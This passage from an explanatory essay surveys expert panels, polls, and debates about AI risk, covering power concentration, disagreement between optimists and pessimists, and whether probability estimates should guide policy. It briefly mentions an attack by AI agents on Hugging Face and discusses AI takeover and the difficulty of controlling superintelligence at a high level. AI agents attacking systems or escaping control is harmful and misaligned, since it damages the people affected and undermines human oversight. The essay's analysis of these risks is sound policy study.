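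The panel was also partly self-selected. Of the 826 people whose invitations the researchers could track, 163 completed the survey. Others joined through professional networks or volunteered through a public form. The experts came from 37 countries, but 79% were from Europe or North America.

When all the experts could choose their three greatest concerns from the full list, no risk came close to a majority. Weapons and cyberattacks led with 27%, followed by power centralisation with 24%. Disinformation came third, slightly ahead of dangerous capabilities, which had 22%. Random choices would have given each risk 12.5% on average. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth among these concerns but twentieth for severity, which suggests people worry about some harms for reasons the severity scale didn't measure.

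The categories also overlap. An AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon belongs under both weapons and dangerous capabilities. Power centralisation includes an unfair distribution of AI's benefits, so a severe rise in ordinary inequality could count towards its 18%. That figure is therefore not an estimate of the chance of a coup. Stead and Hobbs use "extreme concentration" in a much narrower sense.

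The percentages also can't be added together to get the overall chance of a catastrophe, which the experts didn't estimate. They gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing one without new measures. If each had exactly a 10% chance and they were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 85%. If all 18 described the same event, it would be 10%.

### A smaller panel on European policy

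Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025), in *Governing rapid technological change*, used a policy Delphi, a variant of the Delphi method meant to bring out disagreements about policy instead of producing a consensus. They invited 203 European specialists in April 2024 and got 22 responses in the first round and 19 in the second, from 29 people in total. Most were academics, policymakers or members of think tanks and campaign groups. Only two people from industry answered the first round.

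Asked about risks to democratic societies, 55% of the first panel were especially concerned about concentration of power, 46% about disinformation and 41% about algorithmic discrimination. With 22 respondents, 55% is 12 people and 46% is 10, so replacing two respondents could have changed the order. Asking about democratic societies also makes political answers more likely, and the results don't show whether the same people would rank concentration of power above an AI takeover.

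The panel's opinions about regulation are more informative. Its members agreed that whether European rules stay useful as AI changes will depend more on implementation and enforcement than on the rules' scope or technical details. That is close to the institutional view. But the members also thought some of the policies they most wanted, such as more citizen participation, were less likely to happen. Narayanan and Kapoor's resilience policy has the same difficulty.

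### Where the arguments part

Experts who give different probabilities may disagree about facts, about the future or about what matters. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) analysed interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast, which has many guests from science and technology, to try to find out which. They used several language models to break each guest's argument into a conclusion and its premises, and then to sort the premises into present-day factual claims, forecasts, causal claims, definitions and values.

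In one comparison of their views, the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy agree on what AI can do today and that human extinction would be unacceptable. They disagree about how fast AI will improve and whether people could recover from mistakes. LeCun expects people to have AI assistants that block manipulation much as a spam filter blocks junk mail, and says new technologies have always led to countermeasures. Yampolskiy compares permanent control of superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine, and says there would be no second chance after a failure.

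Koçak and colleagues found the same pattern more widely. Optimists and pessimists about existential risk disagreed mainly about causes and forecasts, as did people who disagreed about jobs. Values and definitions mattered more in arguments about AI companions, where people may agree that a chatbot reduces loneliness but disagree about whether it offers real friendship. On existential risk, 82% of pairs of optimistic and pessimistic arguments had incompatible conclusions. For jobs the figure was 37%, so many people who seemed to disagree could both be right.

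The institutional and technology views seem to disagree on similar points. One is a forecast about whether AI will replace the people whom rulers need, and the other is a causal claim about whether good institutions could still restrain rulers who no longer needed those people. More data about present-day companies would therefore do little to narrow the disagreement, but evidence on how far mistakes can be reversed could do more.

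This method is limited because podcast guests aren't a random sample of experts and may not say everything they believe. About three quarters of the conclusions also rested on at least one premise that the guest never stated and the models had to supply. Two people did check the results for 30 speakers. Knowing where people disagree may not help them agree. Koçak and colleagues cite an earlier project in which opposing experts on AI risk worked together for months, but their views hardly moved closer.

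### The chance that a few people end up in control

Concern about concentrated power extends beyond people who want strict rules. Dean Ball, who opposes licensing AI developers, now leads a team at OpenAI that studies how a free society should adapt to AI. In *These Parchment Barriers*, he calls concentration of power the largest and most serious category of risk in the long run, because states may soon be able to use force and raise revenue without the cooperation of many people. He writes that these opinions are his own, not OpenAI's.

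In November 2026 the research organisation Forethought published an estimate of about 23% for the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future, a far more extreme outcome than any in the Delphi studies. 80,000 Hours notes that no country earns more than a quarter of the world's income and no company earns even 1%. Forethought's estimate is one author's judgment, worked out with a simple model, so it is less precise than the figure suggests. It also sets no date by which events could prove it wrong.

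The author puts routes led by companies at only about 8%. If the routes don't overlap, the others add up to about 15 percentage points, and company-led routes make up roughly a third of the total. Rating companies below heads of state is reasonable because heads of state already command soldiers and police, and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic also supports that ranking. But a company that pulled far ahead might help a president take power and then share it, and it is unclear which of them would have led.

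Small changes in assumptions can greatly change an estimate of this kind. Suppose, with invented figures, that a takeover by a tiny group requires four developments, each with a 70% chance if the previous ones have happened. The overall chance is then 24%. It falls to 13% if each step has a 60% chance and rises to 41% at 80%. Two sensible people could easily disagree by ten percentage points about each step, since none of the four has ever happened.

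### Trust in companies and governments

The public and the experts agree more about institutions than about AI's effects. In the second half of 2024, the Pew Research Center asked 5,410 American adults and 1,013 American AI experts the same questions. Among the experts, 56% expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. But 58% of the public and 56% of the experts worried more that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI than that it would go too far.

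Most experts and most of the public lacked confidence in the companies and government that would have to act on AI risk. Among the public, 59% had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly, and 62% said the same of the government's ability to regulate it effectively. The figures for experts were 55% and 53%. Many people evidently want more regulation even though they doubt the government will do it well.

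In spring 2025, Gallup asked about 3,100 American adults whether the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, or develop AI as quickly as possible even if that means fewer rules. Respondents preferred keeping the rules by 80% to 9%. The question didn't mention China or the cost of slower growth, and mentioning either might have reduced the majority.

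The wording of a question affects how much trust people report. When Pew asked people in 25 countries in 2025 whether they trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively, Americans were almost evenly divided, with 44% trusting the United States and 47% not. The 47% is well below the earlier 62%, but "the United States" may sound more trustworthy than "the government", and the answer scales were different. Across the 25 countries, the median share who trusted their own country was 55%.

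These polls show that many people share the institutional view's claim that oversight is weak, but not whether the claim is true or why people want rules. Someone who thinks AI companies are ordinary monopolies and someone who fears rogue AI would both choose "not far enough". All three polls came before the agents' attack on Hugging Face. The November 2026 elections are more recent, but voters were choosing between candidates, so the results don't show which explanation of AI risk they favor.

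### Whether governments should use such probabilities

In a 2024 essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor object to basing policy on numbers like these. They distinguish three ways to get a probability. An insurer can count past car accidents, and an astronomer can calculate an asteroid's path from the laws of physics. Human extinction caused by AI has no past cases to count and no established theory to calculate from, so forecasters rely on subjective judgment. Narayanan and Kapoor think a government that restricts people's freedom owes them a better justification than that.

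A forecaster's good record on other subjects doesn't solve this, because rare events give too little feedback. Suppose one forecaster gives each of 100 unrelated disasters a 1% chance and another gives each 0.1%. Even if the first is right, there is a 37% chance that none of the disasters happens, and then the second looks better. AI specialists and skilled forecasters disagree widely. In a 2022 tournament, the specialists' median estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 was about 3%, while the forecasters' was about 0.4%. The Delphi researchers acknowledge that specialists tend to give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than such forecasters do.

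The objection is strongest against expensive or coercive policies. Suppose a measure would cut the chance of a $100 billion loss by a tenth. If that chance is 20%, the measure saves $2 billion on average, and if it is 2%, it saves $200 million. If the measure costs $1 billion, it is worthwhile in the first case but not the second, so the decision depends on a probability that nobody knows. If it costs $100 million, it is worthwhile in both cases, and experts don't need to agree on the probability. Compulsory incident reports would probably be cheap enough to avoid the objection, while a ban on releasing models for download would not.

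But governments judge probabilities even when they don't write them down. A legislature that does nothing about AI-enabled coups is acting as though the chance were small, and it has no more evidence for that than Forethought has for 23%. Written estimates at least let readers see which assumption they disagree with. They are most useful when the forecaster estimates each step separately and says what event would change the figure. A single score on a Delphi questionnaire or an answer to an opinion poll can't include those details.
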